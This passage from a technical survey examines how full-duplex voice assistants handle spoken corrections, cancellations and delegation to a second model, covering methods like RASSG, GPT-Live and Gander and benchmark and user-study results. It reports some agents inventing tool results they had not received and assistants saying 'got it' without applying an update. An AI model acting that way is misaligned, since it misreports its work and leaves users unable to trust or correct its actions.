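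Newer models have not clearly done better. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (September 2026) reports overall pass rates of 0.56 for GPT-Realtime-2, 0.60 for SeedDuplex and 0.54 for its own model, but gives no separate scores for corrections. In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured 0.65 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which they ran as a turn-based model. They say turn-based models avoid premature tool calls. Gemini 3.5 Flash also had time to reason before answering, so waiting for the speaker to finish may not be the only reason for its higher score.

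Chen and colleagues tried to improve the timing through training. Their model, Duopra, received a reward of 0.1 for acting within three seconds of the end of a complete request, and a penalty of 0.6 for each value it used that the user had already corrected. After the full training, Duopra passed 47.7 per cent of runs on the same recordings, up from 26.0 per cent after the first stage. The training also covered other skills, such as requests with several steps, so the penalty may explain only part of the gain. In the largest remaining group of failures, Duopra used the right tools but a wrong value.

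### Starting early but holding irreversible calls

A correction is easy to apply if the assistant has only done a calculation. In an example from *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026), a user corrects the time spent watching television from 3 hours to 2. The assistant overwrites the number while the user is still talking, then works out the answer from the new value. Correcting an action that affects something outside the assistant needs more care.

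Hooper and colleagues manually sort tools into those that only read information and those that change something. The assistant receives the user's words in short pieces and may plan any call as soon as it has enough information. Read-only calls run immediately, and the rest wait.

Every call has a number. The model can amend a call by writing a new one with the same number, or remove it by writing a removal command with that number. The software also cancels any call that depended on the removed one. If a read-only call has already run but the model hasn't received its result, the software discards the result.

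A banking assistant built this way could handle the transfer as follows:

| Heard so far | Account look-up (call 1) | Transfer (call 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" | Runs at once | Holds 50 euros |
| "...no, 40" | Keeps its result | Replaces 50 with 40 |
| End of the request | Keeps its result | Sends 40 euros |

The held call runs at a "commit point", once the software has signalled that the user's request is complete and the model has stopped editing its existing calls. A pause or a call with a new number marks the end of editing. Hooper and colleagues took the idea from computer processors, which may prepare to write to memory early but hold the write until the instruction is certain. The commit point also resembles the older scheme in which components add, revoke and commit units of speech.

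The signal that Hooper and colleagues call a "final confirmation" means only that the software has judged the request to be complete; the user doesn't confirm anything. If the turn detector mistakes the pause before "no, 40" for the end of the request, the assistant may still send 50 euros. The protection is therefore only as reliable as end-of-turn detection, which earlier tests found to be weak in many assistants.

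Hooper and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary agent that waits for the full request. HotpotQA contains questions that need several searches, and TinyAgent contains personal-assistant tasks on a laptop, some of which change data.

| Model and test | Accuracy, ordinary agent | Accuracy, early start | Delay, ordinary agent | Delay, early start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, HotpotQA | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
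| OpenAI Realtime, TinyAgent | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 68.6% | 67.5% | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TinyAgent | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 70.4% | 68.7% | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TinyAgent | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |

The TinyAgent results are encouraging because the assistant cut the delay by 39 to 50 per cent even though it had to hold back every call that changed data. Most of the time saved seems to come from reasoning and looking things up early, which an assistant can do without risking a wrong payment.

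These requests were written, however, and a speech synthesiser supplied the timing. Hooper and colleagues also collected 177 usable spoken requests, with hesitations and changes of mind, from 24 people working on the project. Starting early reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on these from 22.0 to 13.6 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B's from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent. It also increased the average delay from 9.3 to 14.3 seconds for Qwen and from 5.6 to 9.3 seconds for Llama, because the models kept repeating actions. Hooper's team timed only ten requests and reported no OpenAI results on this set.

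Part of the low accuracy may come from the test itself. The rules for writing the correct answers require a plan to include all the initial tool calls, even when the speaker changes their mind. Taken literally, this would penalize an assistant for rightly dropping an abandoned call. But the ordinary agent was tested under the same rules, so they don't easily explain why the agent that started early did worse.

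### Cancelling before the deadline

Hu and Wang's method, Repair-Aware Semantic Survival Gating (RASSG), suits tools that allow cancellation for a limited time. It starts the tool call while the user is still speaking, then keeps estimating whether the value it used will turn out to be wrong.

About once a second, a speech recogniser transcribes everything heard so far, and a parser extracts the value from the text. RASSG launches the call when three results in a row contain the same value. If someone slowly says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert, no, 40", the parser might extract "50" three times before the speaker reaches "no", and RASSG would launch the call with 50.

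The call then has a deadline $b$, after which nobody can undo it:

$$b = \min\{c + w,\ \max(c,\ s + \ell)\}$$

A call becomes final when its cancellation window closes or its underlying work is complete, whichever comes first. The window closes at $c + w$, where $c$ is the time when the current version of the call started and $w$ is how long the tool allows for cancellation. The work is complete at $s + \ell$, where $s$ is the time it started and $\ell$ is how many seconds it takes.

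For example, suppose a tool call takes four seconds and can be cancelled during the first three. A call launched at time 0 becomes final at 3 seconds. If the user changes the value at 2 seconds and the assistant can keep the work done so far, $c$ becomes 2 while $s$ stays at 0, which moves the deadline to 4 seconds. The new version finishes sooner than a fresh start would, but the user has only two seconds to correct it again instead of three.

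After a correction, the assistant can keep earlier work only if it doesn't depend on the changed value. For example, if the assistant has already found Robert's account for a payment, it can still use that result if the user changes the amount, but not if the user changes the recipient.

A small neural network estimates the probability $p$ that the current value is wrong. It uses the recogniser's confidence, the earlier readings, the words so far, any pauses and how long the value has remained unchanged. At the last moment when a cancellation could still take effect in time, RASSG cancels the call if

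$$C_{\text{stale}}\,p > C_{\text{cancel}} + \beta\,g\,(1-p)$$

- $C_{\text{stale}}$ is the cost of carrying out the action with a wrong value.
- $C_{\text{cancel}}$ is the fixed cost of cancelling.
- $\beta$ is the cost of each second of delay.
- $g$ is the number of seconds of useful work that cancelling would throw away.

The left side is the expected loss from letting the call continue, and the right side is the loss from cancelling, including the work discarded if the value was right. With $C_{\text{stale}} = 10$, $C_{\text{cancel}} = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ per second and $g = 2$ seconds, the rule becomes $10p > 1 + (1-p)$, so RASSG cancels once $p$ exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18.

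The threshold depends on the cost of a wrong action and the amount of work that cancelling would lose. If a wrong payment cost 100 instead of 10, RASSG would cancel if $p$ exceeded about 0.02. With the original cost but six seconds of work to lose, it would cancel only if $p$ exceeded about 0.31.

RASSG can cancel a call before the new value arrives. When the user says "no", the parser still outputs 50, but the network may already mark that value as doubtful. A system that waits for "40" before withdrawing the old call could miss the deadline. If the new value does arrive in time, RASSG replaces the old value directly and keeps any work it can reuse.

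### What RASSG achieved

Hu and Wang tested the method on 1,200 synthetic recordings designed around corrections, then on the 100 human recordings from Full-Duplex-Bench v3. They simulated the tools and gave them fixed, known running times and cancellation windows.

| Method | Stale execution, synthetic speech | Average delay, synthetic speech | Stale execution, human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
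| Wait for the end of speech | 0.58% | 8.68 s | 40% |
| Launch after two matching results | 50.00% | 3.95 s | 65% |
| Launch at once, withdraw if the value changes | 50.00% | 3.48 s | 77% |
| RASSG | 3.15% | 3.68 s | 57% |

The "launch at once" method is Hu and Wang's adaptation of Hooper and colleagues' system. Their version leaves out the rule that holds irreversible calls until the request is complete, so its 50 per cent result isn't a fair measure of the original design. Hu and Wang say that with this rule, it would behave like the method that waits.

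On synthetic speech, RASSG was about as fast as the other early methods and had far fewer stale executions. Almost all of this reduction came from cancellation. When Hu and Wang kept the same launches but switched off this kind of cancellation, the stale rate rose to 49.92 per cent.

Two different methods failed on exactly 50 per cent of the recordings, perhaps because the recordings come in pairs that start identically and then either continue or change the value. If half of the 1,200 recordings contained no correction, those two methods failed on every recording that did contain one, and RASSG failed on about 6 per cent of those.

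Requiring more matching results before launch makes the method safer but slower:

| Matching results required | Stale execution | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.78% | 3.04 s |
| 2 | 16.86% | 3.27 s |
| 3 | 3.15% | 3.68 s |
| 4 | 0.88% | 4.45 s |

Hu and Wang chose three because the fourth adds more delay for a smaller gain. For a bank transfer, removing almost three-quarters of the remaining errors seems worth an extra 0.77 seconds.

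Of the human recordings, 57 per cent still ended in a stale execution, mainly because the parser misunderstood the request. In 40 of those 57 cases, the parser still had a wrong value after the user had finished speaking, and the method that waits for the end of the utterance failed too. Hu and Wang used the same parser for every method, a small language model with 3 billion parameters.

The 57 per cent is not the share of corrections that RASSG missed, because most of these recordings contain no self-correction, and Hu and Wang count an action as stale whenever it uses a wrong value, even if the parser misread it. Where the final reading was correct, stale execution fell from 50.00 per cent with the method that needs two matching results to 32.14 per cent with RASSG. Those figures would correspond to 14 and 9 recordings out of 28, so the evidence of a benefit on human speech is thin.

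RASSG would also face harder conditions outside the laboratory. Hu and Wang assume that a cancellation takes effect within 20 milliseconds and that the assistant knows exactly when an action becomes final. Banks and shops may not guarantee this. A developer must also choose the costs in the rule, and an unreliable estimate of $p$ would make the threshold meaningless.

### Choosing a safeguard for each action

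To deal with late corrections, an assistant can wait until the request is complete, ask for confirmation, cancel an action in progress, or compensate for one that has finished. The best choice depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be and whether it can be undone.

| Action | Result of a premature call | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up flights or a balance | A wasted search | Start early and discard the result |
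| Filling in a form or basket | A wrong entry on the screen | Start early and edit the entry |
| Reserving a table with free cancellation | A wrong reservation for a short time | Wait for the end of the request, and cancel after a late correction |
| Sending a message | The recipient may read it | Prepare a draft and ask for confirmation |
| Paying someone | The bank may be unable to recover the money | Prepare the payment, read it back and ask for confirmation |
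| Moving a robot's arm | Damage or injury | Carry out short movements that the user can stop |

Waiting is simple and often sufficient for an action that is easy to reverse. On the synthetic recordings, waiting left 0.58 per cent of actions stale, a lower share than any version of RASSG in the tables, but it added a delay of about five seconds. A user might accept that delay for a reservation but not for every weather forecast.

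Waiting for the user to finish can't correct a misunderstanding. In the 40 human recordings that failed even after the user had finished, a read-back would have given the user a chance to notice the wrong value. This is a strong reason to confirm payments, even with an assistant that never acts early. Confirmation adds an exchange, and it fails if the user agrees without listening or the assistant takes "mm-hm" for a yes. Asking before every search would also make people less attentive when the question matters.

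Some developers build the confirmation requirement into training. For tasks that change data, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* describes checks on the final state of the database, any unauthorised changes, and whether the assistant confirmed the details first. An assistant that reaches the right final state still fails if it skipped a required confirmation. For payments, this is a better standard than checking only the result, because an assistant that guessed correctly once may guess wrong the next time.

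Cancelling is most useful for the actions in the middle of the table, which have real consequences but which the service allows time to withdraw. The assistant has to send a cancellation to the software doing the work and wait for a reply, because falling silent doesn't stop the action. This is harder when the assistant has passed the task to a second model.

If the bank doesn't reply, the assistant can't tell whether the 50 euros have left the account, so it should check before sending 40. Xu and colleagues recommend that after any action, the assistant observe what changed, compare that with what the user wanted, and only then recover or compensate. They also note that the simulated tools in many tests leave out timeouts and half-completed changes, the cases where the check matters most.

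Compensation is the last resort because it creates a new transaction without erasing the old one. Robert may refuse to return the extra 10 euros, or take a week to answer. Similarly, sending a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the wrong message.

It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. A credit check looks like a search but may leave a mark on the customer's record, so a developer who classed it as read-only would let the assistant run it too early. A payment may be easy to withdraw while it is queued but impossible a few seconds later. The assistant therefore has to check the current state of each action as well as the type of tool it called.

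Physical actions can be even harder to reverse. MIRA, a robot system that Xu and colleagues describe, plans its movements well ahead but releases only a short stretch at a time. If someone interrupts, the robot can drop the rest of the plan. An assistant could handle a long list of payments the same way, sending one at a time and leaving time for a correction before the next.

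## Voice assistants that pass work to a second model, from July 2026

A developer can cancel a payment in time only if the user's correction reaches the software doing the work, which is increasingly a second model. In this arrangement, called delegation, a voice model hands reasoning or action to another model and continues the conversation in the meantime. This spares the user a long silence, but a correction must pass from the voice model to the second model before it can take effect.

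### How GPT-Live divides the work

OpenAI released GPT-Live in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. Its voice model determines when to speak, so Uberti, Malkani and their colleagues removed the turn detector from the audio path. Sound now travels between the user's device and the voice model on a fast route, while delegation and tool use run on a separate one, so a slow search can delay its own result but can't make the voice stutter.

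When a request needs a web search or careful reasoning, the voice model passes it to a second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. To save time, the server starts a session with the second model at the beginning of the conversation and loads the context in advance. The voice model can talk while it waits, though Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that this can't hide an arbitrarily long delay.

Two weeks later the same technology reached the ChatGPT desktop app. Fortune (2026) reported that it works there with Codex, OpenAI's programming product. Users can start tasks by voice, check their progress and coordinate several agents through one conversation, according to OpenAI's release notes. They can also control the computer itself. A missed correction matters more here, because an agent may be editing files. OpenAI says that on the web and on phones, a task still running when the user hangs up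 can continue in text, so ending the call may not stop it.

Other companies have been able to build on GPT-Live-1 since 10 September, at 5 US cents a minute for the voice model. They can pair it with a second model from OpenAI or another company. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1. In early trials by the language-teaching company Speak, the spoken tutor interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than earlier turn-based systems. Fewer interruptions should also help with mid-utterance corrections.

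Developers choose between two forms of delegation. With Responses delegation, OpenAI runs the second model and supplies it with the conversation. With client delegation, the developer's application does both. Either way, the application checks permissions, asks for any required confirmation and keeps track of the task.

### Where "cancel that" can get lost

Suppose the second model is preparing to send 50 euros to Robert while the voice model chats about the weather, and the user says "Cancel that." The table traces this command through a product built on GPT-Live. The middle column comes from developer guides, mainly OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* and its guide to delegation and tools. The last column is inference.

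| Step | What OpenAI documents | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The voice model hears the words. | It may keep speaking briefly after an interruption. | It misses a short phrase under its own voice. |
| It interprets them. | "Stop talking" concerns only speech, while "Cancel my booking" requires action by the second model. | It takes "cancel that" as a request to be quiet. |
| It hands the request over. | It must generate a special marker. Saying "I'm checking that" doesn't show that any work has started. | It says "Okay, cancelled" and hands nothing over. |
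| The application works out the request. | With client delegation, it receives an identifier and a time but no words. It must take the words from a transcript that may contain mistakes. | The notice arrives before the words, and the application repeats an older request. |
| The application stops the work. | Interrupting the voice, sending it a new instruction or queuing text for the second model doesn't cancel work in progress. | The developer relies on one of these to do so. |
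| The bank receives the cancellation. | The application should confirm that it succeeded before the assistant says so. | The payment goes through first. |
| A result comes back. | The application should ignore results from an outdated request. | The assistant announces the old result as if the user still wanted it. |

Deciding whether to hand a request over is hard in any system of this kind. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), which describes a similar pair of models, notes that an overconfident voice model will try to answer questions it can't handle, while an overcautious one will send even greetings to the slower model. An unnecessary handover wastes a few seconds, but failing to hand over a cancellation could cost the user 50 euros, so a developer should probably instruct the voice model to hand over anything that might be a cancellation.

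The two forms of delegation have different weaknesses. With client delegation, the application must reconstruct the request from transcript fragments that arrive unevenly, with no signal that the user has finished, but it can inspect each result and discard it before the voice model receives it. With Responses delegation, the developer doesn't have to reconstruct the request, but the second model's answer can go straight to the voice model. An application's command to continue also has to wait until the second model has finished its current response. OpenAI documents this queue only for the application's commands, but if a spoken cancellation waits in it too, the cancellation will arrive after the response it should have stopped.

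The best protection against acting on an outdated request is a check immediately before the action. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* gives the example of a user who has confirmed an appointment for Thursday and then says, "Actually, Friday instead." The application should record Friday, clear the confirmation for Thursday and give the task a new version number. Before it books anything, it compares the date, slot and confirmation with the current request. If the second model still tries to book Thursday, the application skips the call and reports that it did so. If the Thursday booking has already succeeded, the application must deal with it before attempting another.

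Ordinary code can make this comparison, so it doesn't depend on the second model detecting the change. But it works only if the application has already received the change, so the first four steps in the table are the most dangerous. An application that never receives "cancel that" will compare the payment with the old request and find a match.

When several agents are running, the application also has to determine which job the user means by "that". Uberti and Malkani don't describe how ChatGPT does this or how it cancels delegated work.

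*DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026) keeps unwanted results out of the conversation with a ledger that determines which jobs may still deliver a result. In its example, a user asks for the game Snake, then cancels it and asks for Tetris while the work is under way. The assistant presents Tetris once the user pauses. This suits games because an unwanted copy of Snake does no harm. For a cancelled payment, a ledger that controlled only what the assistant says would make things worse, because the money could leave the account without the user being told.

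### Two records of who said what

GPT-Live works with continuous sound, but ChatGPT's screen, its usage analysis and parts of its safety systems still need separate messages, each with one speaker. A server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor. Uberti and Malkani explain that it keeps a provisional and a final version of the result. In the provisional version, the text, timing and speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. The server finalises the message once one speaker has held the floor long enough.

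The screen uses the provisional version of each message because it can redraw a message that changes, while the usage analysis waits for the final version. With a single record, the server would have to either finalise messages early, which would break the conversation into fragments and sometimes put them in the wrong order, or wait, which would make the captions lag behind the speech.

The provisional version is less stable when the user and assistant speak at the same time. If the assistant says "mm-hm" during the user's sentence, the server usually shouldn't create a separate message, but it often should if the assistant says something substantive. The first syllable is hardly enough to distinguish the two cases. A user's one-word "stop" may also stay provisional for longer than a full sentence because the user's turn is so short.

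When the user and the assistant talk over each other, the order of the final record could be misleading. The server tries to keep the assistant's displayed answer in one piece even when the user speaks in the middle of it. Suppose the user says "No, 40" straight after the assistant says "Robert", and the assistant carries on briefly with "from your savings". If the final record keeps the answer whole, the objection may appear below it, as though the user had heard about the savings account before objecting. Keeping the answer whole makes the conversation easier to read but harder to use as evidence of what the user agreed to.

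Neither the provisional nor the final transcript is a good trigger for cancelling a payment. The final transcript comes late, and the provisional one may briefly attribute the assistant's "I can cancel that" to the user. OpenAI advises developers to keep decisions about cancelling work separate from how they group text into messages. It sends the user's and the assistant's words as separate fragments with approximate times, and fragments from both can arrive at the same time. Developers who turn on storage can also download a recording with the user on the left channel and the assistant on the right. This preserves overlapping speech, but the recording may include assistant speech that the user's device never played.

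The voice model's memory is also an unreliable record. When a conversation fills more than 90 per cent of its 128,000-token limit, GPT-Live switches to a fresh copy of the voice model, which receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history. This history contains recent messages and perhaps a summary of older ones. A condition given early in a long call, such as "not before Friday", may be lost in the switch unless the application has stored it.

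### Gander's explicit commands

*Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Ji, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes Gander, a system from Tencent and several universities that divides the work in much the same way. Its voice model, which can also process video, is adapted from the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5. The second model is a general agent, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and needs no extra training. Software between the two models starts jobs, tracks them and delivers the results.

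GPT-Live's client delegation tells the application only that the voice model wants help. Gander's voice model has to name the operation it wants:

- "task_start" begins a new job.
- "task_send" adds to or changes a running job. It can also put a question to a read-only copy, so that "How far have you got?" doesn't disturb the work.
- "task_resolve" cancels a job, or answers a request for permission by allowing an action once, allowing it for the whole session or refusing it.

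A spoken "cancel that" should therefore become an explicit command that ordinary software can enforce. The voice model could still choose the wrong command. If it used "task_send", the second model would receive the words as new information, and the payment would continue until that model interpreted them correctly. When the assistant asks for permission, there is also the familiar risk that it takes "mm-hm" for a yes.

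Gander limits the damage from a bad paraphrase by tying each command to the user's last confirmed turn rather than relying on a description generated by the voice model. If the user says 40 and the voice model writes 50, the system should use the 40 from the transcript. This is probably slower, since the system has to establish where the turn ended before it can confirm it.

The voice model also processes input in one-second windows, so a "cancel" can wait almost a second before the model processes it, as with BayLing-Duplex's blocks. The model retains only 128 windows, or about two minutes, so it relies on the software's task record when a user cancels something older. Ji and colleagues offer a mode in which a third model plans jobs in more detail, but cancellations bypass that model. This seems right, because another model in the path would add delay and could make mistakes.

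Ji and colleagues evaluated Gander with human ratings, example conversations and established tests such as Full-Duplex-Bench. They left broader, longer tasks for later work, so it is not yet known how reliably Gander chooses the right command halfway through a long job.

### Requests that change while tools run

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He et al., November 2026) tested this kind of coordination directly. A simulated user with a synthetic voice held 140 conversations with each of five commercial agents, 700 in total. The scenarios covered six areas of everyday life, including travel, cooking and shopping. The tools were simulated and had fixed running times, so the user could change a request at a chosen point in the work.

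In the main part of the test, the user makes five requests at once, and the tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds. While the tools run, the user asks to hear one result first, withdraws one request or adds a sixth. For example, a driver with a low battery might want the charging stations first. Each kind of change has 20 cases, so one case is worth 5 percentage points.

| | GPT-Live | GPT Realtime 1.5 | GPT Realtime 2 | Grok Voice 3.0 | Gemini 3.8 Live |
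|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivers every required result** | | | | | |
| No change | 90% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| New priority | 85% | 80% | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Withdrawn request | 90% | 80% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Added request | 55% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Overall figure for changed requests | 30% | 55% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| **Follows the change itself** | | | | | |
| Reports the priority result first | 80% | 95% | 10% | 35% | 75% |
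| Leaves out the withdrawn result | 40% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Reports the added result | 75% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

He and colleagues emphasise that no agent delivered all the required results in more than 55 per cent of cases after a change. Yet Realtime 1.5, the best agent on this measure, scored 75 to 80 per cent on each of the three kinds of change, so the overall figure seems to count only scenarios in which the agent succeeded with all three. On a plain average of the three, Realtime 1.5 delivered everything in 78 per cent of cases, GPT-Live in 77, Realtime 2 in 75, Grok in 58 and Gemini in 47.

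Complete delivery fell most when the user added a request. Averaged over the five agents, it was 80 per cent when the user changed nothing, 74 per cent after a withdrawal, 68 per cent after a new priority and 59 per cent after an addition. Agents nearly always reported the result the user had just asked for and then omitted an earlier one, much like the "objective displacement" in EchoChain.

Worse, after a change, Grok and Gemini sometimes invented results for other tools, in some cases before those tools had finished. He and colleagues don't report how often this happened. An invented confirmation that the bank has cancelled a payment is more serious than an invented weather report, because it could stop the user from checking.

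### What the withdrawal scores measure

GPT-Live did much worse than the other agents when users withdrew a request. It announced the unwanted result in 12 of 20 cases, while the next worst, Grok, did so in 3. With only 20 cases, GPT-Live's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent, but the gap between the agents is unlikely to be due to chance. The same voice model, paired with a strong second model, completed 84.7 per cent of English tasks in τ-Voice, so an agent that completes tasks well may still fail to drop a task when the user withdraws it.

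The cause may be that the two models run separately. If the second model continues after the withdrawal, the voice model reads out its result. OpenAI tells developers to discard such results in the application. He and colleagues describe no such filter in their test software, so the 40 per cent may show how GPT-Live behaves without a safeguard that a careful developer would add.

High scores also don't show that the other agents cancelled anything, because an agent passes if it leaves the withdrawn result out of its report, whether or not the tool stopped. An agent that sent Robert the 50 euros and never mentioned it would pass, as would one that reported nothing. Gemini left out the withdrawn result in 90 per cent of cases but delivered the other four in only 50 per cent, so it may sometimes have left out the withdrawn result by accident rather than because of the correction.

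Realtime 1.5 may have benefited from being slow, because a user who changes a request early will often do so before a slow agent has begun the work. It was the only agent that ran its tools one after another, and with several tools it took 37 seconds on average to start each one, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the other agents.

The agents handled simple questions about progress well, answering between 92.5 and 100 per cent of the time when the user asked twice during a 60-second job how it was going.

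### Reports that the user interrupts

The other part of the test begins after the tools have finished. While the agent reads out a five-item report, the user either asks it to pause or asks a question about what it has just said. The agent should then continue from the right place.

| | GPT-Live | GPT Realtime 1.5 | GPT Realtime 2 | Grok Voice 3.0 | Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop latency | 2.53 s | 1.15 s | 1.07 s | 1.69 s | 2.38 s |
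| Resumes after a pause | 100% | 80% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| Resumes after a question | 90% | 30% | 0% | 55% | 70% |
| Information omitted after a pause | 0% | 8% | 78% | 6% | 43% |
| Information omitted after a question | 7% | 61% | 80% | 40% | 66% |
| Information omitted, average | 3.5% | 34.5% | 79% | 23% | 54.5% |

GPT-Live was the slowest to stop but by far the best at continuing afterwards. Realtime 2 stopped fastest but then lost almost four of the five items on average. The slow stop doesn't explain GPT-Live's success, because He and colleagues didn't count items that an agent spoke while the user was talking. A test of stop latency alone would rank Realtime 2 above GPT-Live, which is the wrong order for anyone who needs the whole report.

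Agents were less likely to resume the report after a question than after a pause, although they had instructions to resume after both. All five answered the user's question every time, but on average they then returned to the report in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent after a pause. He and colleagues suggest that "hold on" implies that the user wants the rest later, while a question gives the agent a new goal.

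Gemini resumed its report after 90 per cent of pauses but still omitted 43 per cent of the information. One possible reason is that an agent counts unplayed audio as delivered, as happened with the unheard fee.

These results compare complete set-ups, so they can't show how much delegation helped or hurt. GPT-Live ran in real time with GPT-5.6-Terra as its second model. The other four systems used their default voice activity detectors and a simulated clock that could stop while the user's next line was being prepared. Grok's rules also required it to wait for every tool to finish before reporting any result. Isolating the effect of delegation would require running the same voice model with and without a second model.

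### Deciding whose words should change the task

Li and colleagues built DuplexLedger to test whether a voice model passes on corrections faithfully without also passing on remarks meant for someone else. It has 1,094 generated conversations in Chinese and English, with pauses, interruptions, backchannels and speech addressed to other people. Just over half of the entries in its answer key are things to ignore, and only 8 per cent are updates.

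The five open models that Li and colleagues tested rarely gave the latest value of a fact, and most also took in many details they should have ignored.

| | Gives the latest value | Adopts a detail it should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | 25.5% | 48.2% |
| Freeze-Omni | 11.6% | 65.9% |
| PersonaPlex | 5.9% | 79.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Moshi | 2.2% | 44.2% |

Lychee-FD was the best at updating but accepted almost half of the distracting details. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which Gander's voice model is based on, was the best at ignoring them but very poor at updating. The models rarely gave an outdated value (the highest rate was 3.4 per cent), so most wrong answers seem to have contained neither the old value nor the new one, because the model had lost the fact or couldn't retrieve it.

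The models didn't all face the same challenges, because a model can be interrupted only while it is speaking. PersonaPlex faced 94 per cent of the planned challenges and Moshi only 45 per cent. All five models are open, and commercial ones may remember better. Even so, results this poor support OpenAI's advice to keep the state of a task outside the voice model.

During a task, a user may change what an agent is allowed to do as well as the details of the task. A manager might approve an agent's plan to send a contract and then say, "Wait, don't send anything until legal has seen it." APEX-Voice, a test by Puneet Mathur and Dinesh Manocha (2026), covers this case. According to He and colleagues, it plays recorded remarks at chosen stages of professional tasks and checks whether the agent respects corrections and changes to its permissions. It also includes withdrawn tasks.

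When several people share an assistant, permission depends on who is speaking. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups whose members have different goals and authority. The best agent met every requirement in 65 per cent of the cases that involved tools, and all the capable systems succeeded less often with larger groups. The paper also notes that the tools accept whatever identity the agent gives for the person making a request, without checking the voice. If a child says "cancel that" and the agent attributes the words to a parent, the tool cannot detect the mistake.

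## What interruption errors do to users, and to which users

An assistant that mishandles a correction can harm users in two ways. It can cut them off or talk over them, which they notice at once. It can also say "got it" and change nothing, which they may not discover until, for example, a payment has gone out for the wrong amount. Several experiments with people have measured the first kind of harm, but none seems to have measured the second.

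### Cut-offs, missed interruptions and late answers

Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, had 39 adults discuss ethical dilemmas, which make people pause to think, with two versions of a robot head for seven minutes each. One version treated about a second of silence as the end of the user's turn and showed a red light while it wasn't listening. The other used the user's words and voice to predict when they would finish, and let them interrupt. Afterwards, participants played back the conversations and marked each place where they felt the robot hadn't let them speak.

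The predicting robot interrupted people in 6.9 per cent of its turns, compared with 16.6 per cent for the silence-based robot. Participants rated the predicting robot as more fluent and easier to talk to, and 27 of them preferred it. Fourteen complaints about the silence-based robot were about having too little time to speak or having to rush, and six were about stressful interruptions. But nine people preferred the silence-based robot, partly because the red light helped them pace the conversation.

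The ratings can't isolate the effect of cut-offs, because the robots differed in several ways. The researchers had also told participants that they could talk to one robot as they would to a human, and had shown them that the other might interrupt.

*Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that tried to work out why a user was interrupting before deciding whether to stop. To provoke interruptions, the study gave 21 participants two tasks, one of them timed, and had the robot sometimes talk for a minute without a break. The robot handled 104 of 111 interruptions successfully. The more interruptions it mishandled, the less participants felt heard and respected (a correlation of −0.43) and the less satisfied they were (−0.35). But there were only seven failures across 42 sessions, so a few unhappy participants could account for both correlations.

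Participants differed in how they wanted a system to respond to interruptions. Three of Cao and colleagues' participants found the robot hard to interrupt because they wanted it to give way every time. *PersonaKit (PK)* (2026) reports a pilot, completed by only five people, in which one participant liked a drill-sergeant character because it ignored interruptions.

The best evidence of how needless stops affect users is still the 2013 bus information line, where callers hung up more often when the system stopped and asked them to repeat themselves. Current systems still leave long gaps. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played a haulier's recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight prices. The two cascaded systems, built with the software kits Pipecat and LiveKit, stopped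 at 47 of 50 backchannels, with median silences of 2.1 and 3.3 seconds. The third, GPT-Live, stopped at 20 of 29, but it also fell silent at 13 of 29 comparison points where the caller said nothing, so some of those stops were probably pauses it would have made anyway. Because the caller was a recording, the study shows only how long a real caller would have waited, not how they would have reacted.

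Late answers are easier to study. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to nine virtual-reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they had finished speaking, so the characters couldn't cut them off by mistake. At 6.5 seconds, people found the characters less competent and more uncomfortable to talk to than at 1.5 seconds, and were less willing to talk to them again. At 4 seconds, they noticed the wait, but their other ratings weren't significantly worse. A filler such as "Hmm, let's see" made a long wait feel shorter but didn't significantly improve how competent the characters seemed.

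People sometimes take a delay as a sign of thinking rather than incompetence. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), where people gave prompts to a language model, 43 of the 140 who commented on a delay took it to mean the model was thinking. Only 7 per cent called delays frustrating or disruptive.

*When2Talk* (2026) compared two policies for when an in-car agent should speak, with 41 participants. One policy scored much lower for disruption (2.02 against 3.98) but only a little higher for trust (5.08 against 4.66), and the trust difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, better timing clearly makes an assistant less irritating, but it is uncertain whether people trust it more.

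### "Got it" when nothing has changed

In tests with simulated users, assistants have acknowledged an update and then not applied it. None of the experiments above produced this error on purpose or checked whether participants would notice it. Technical evaluations rarely look for it either. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked the actions an agent had carried out or their effects outside the conversation.

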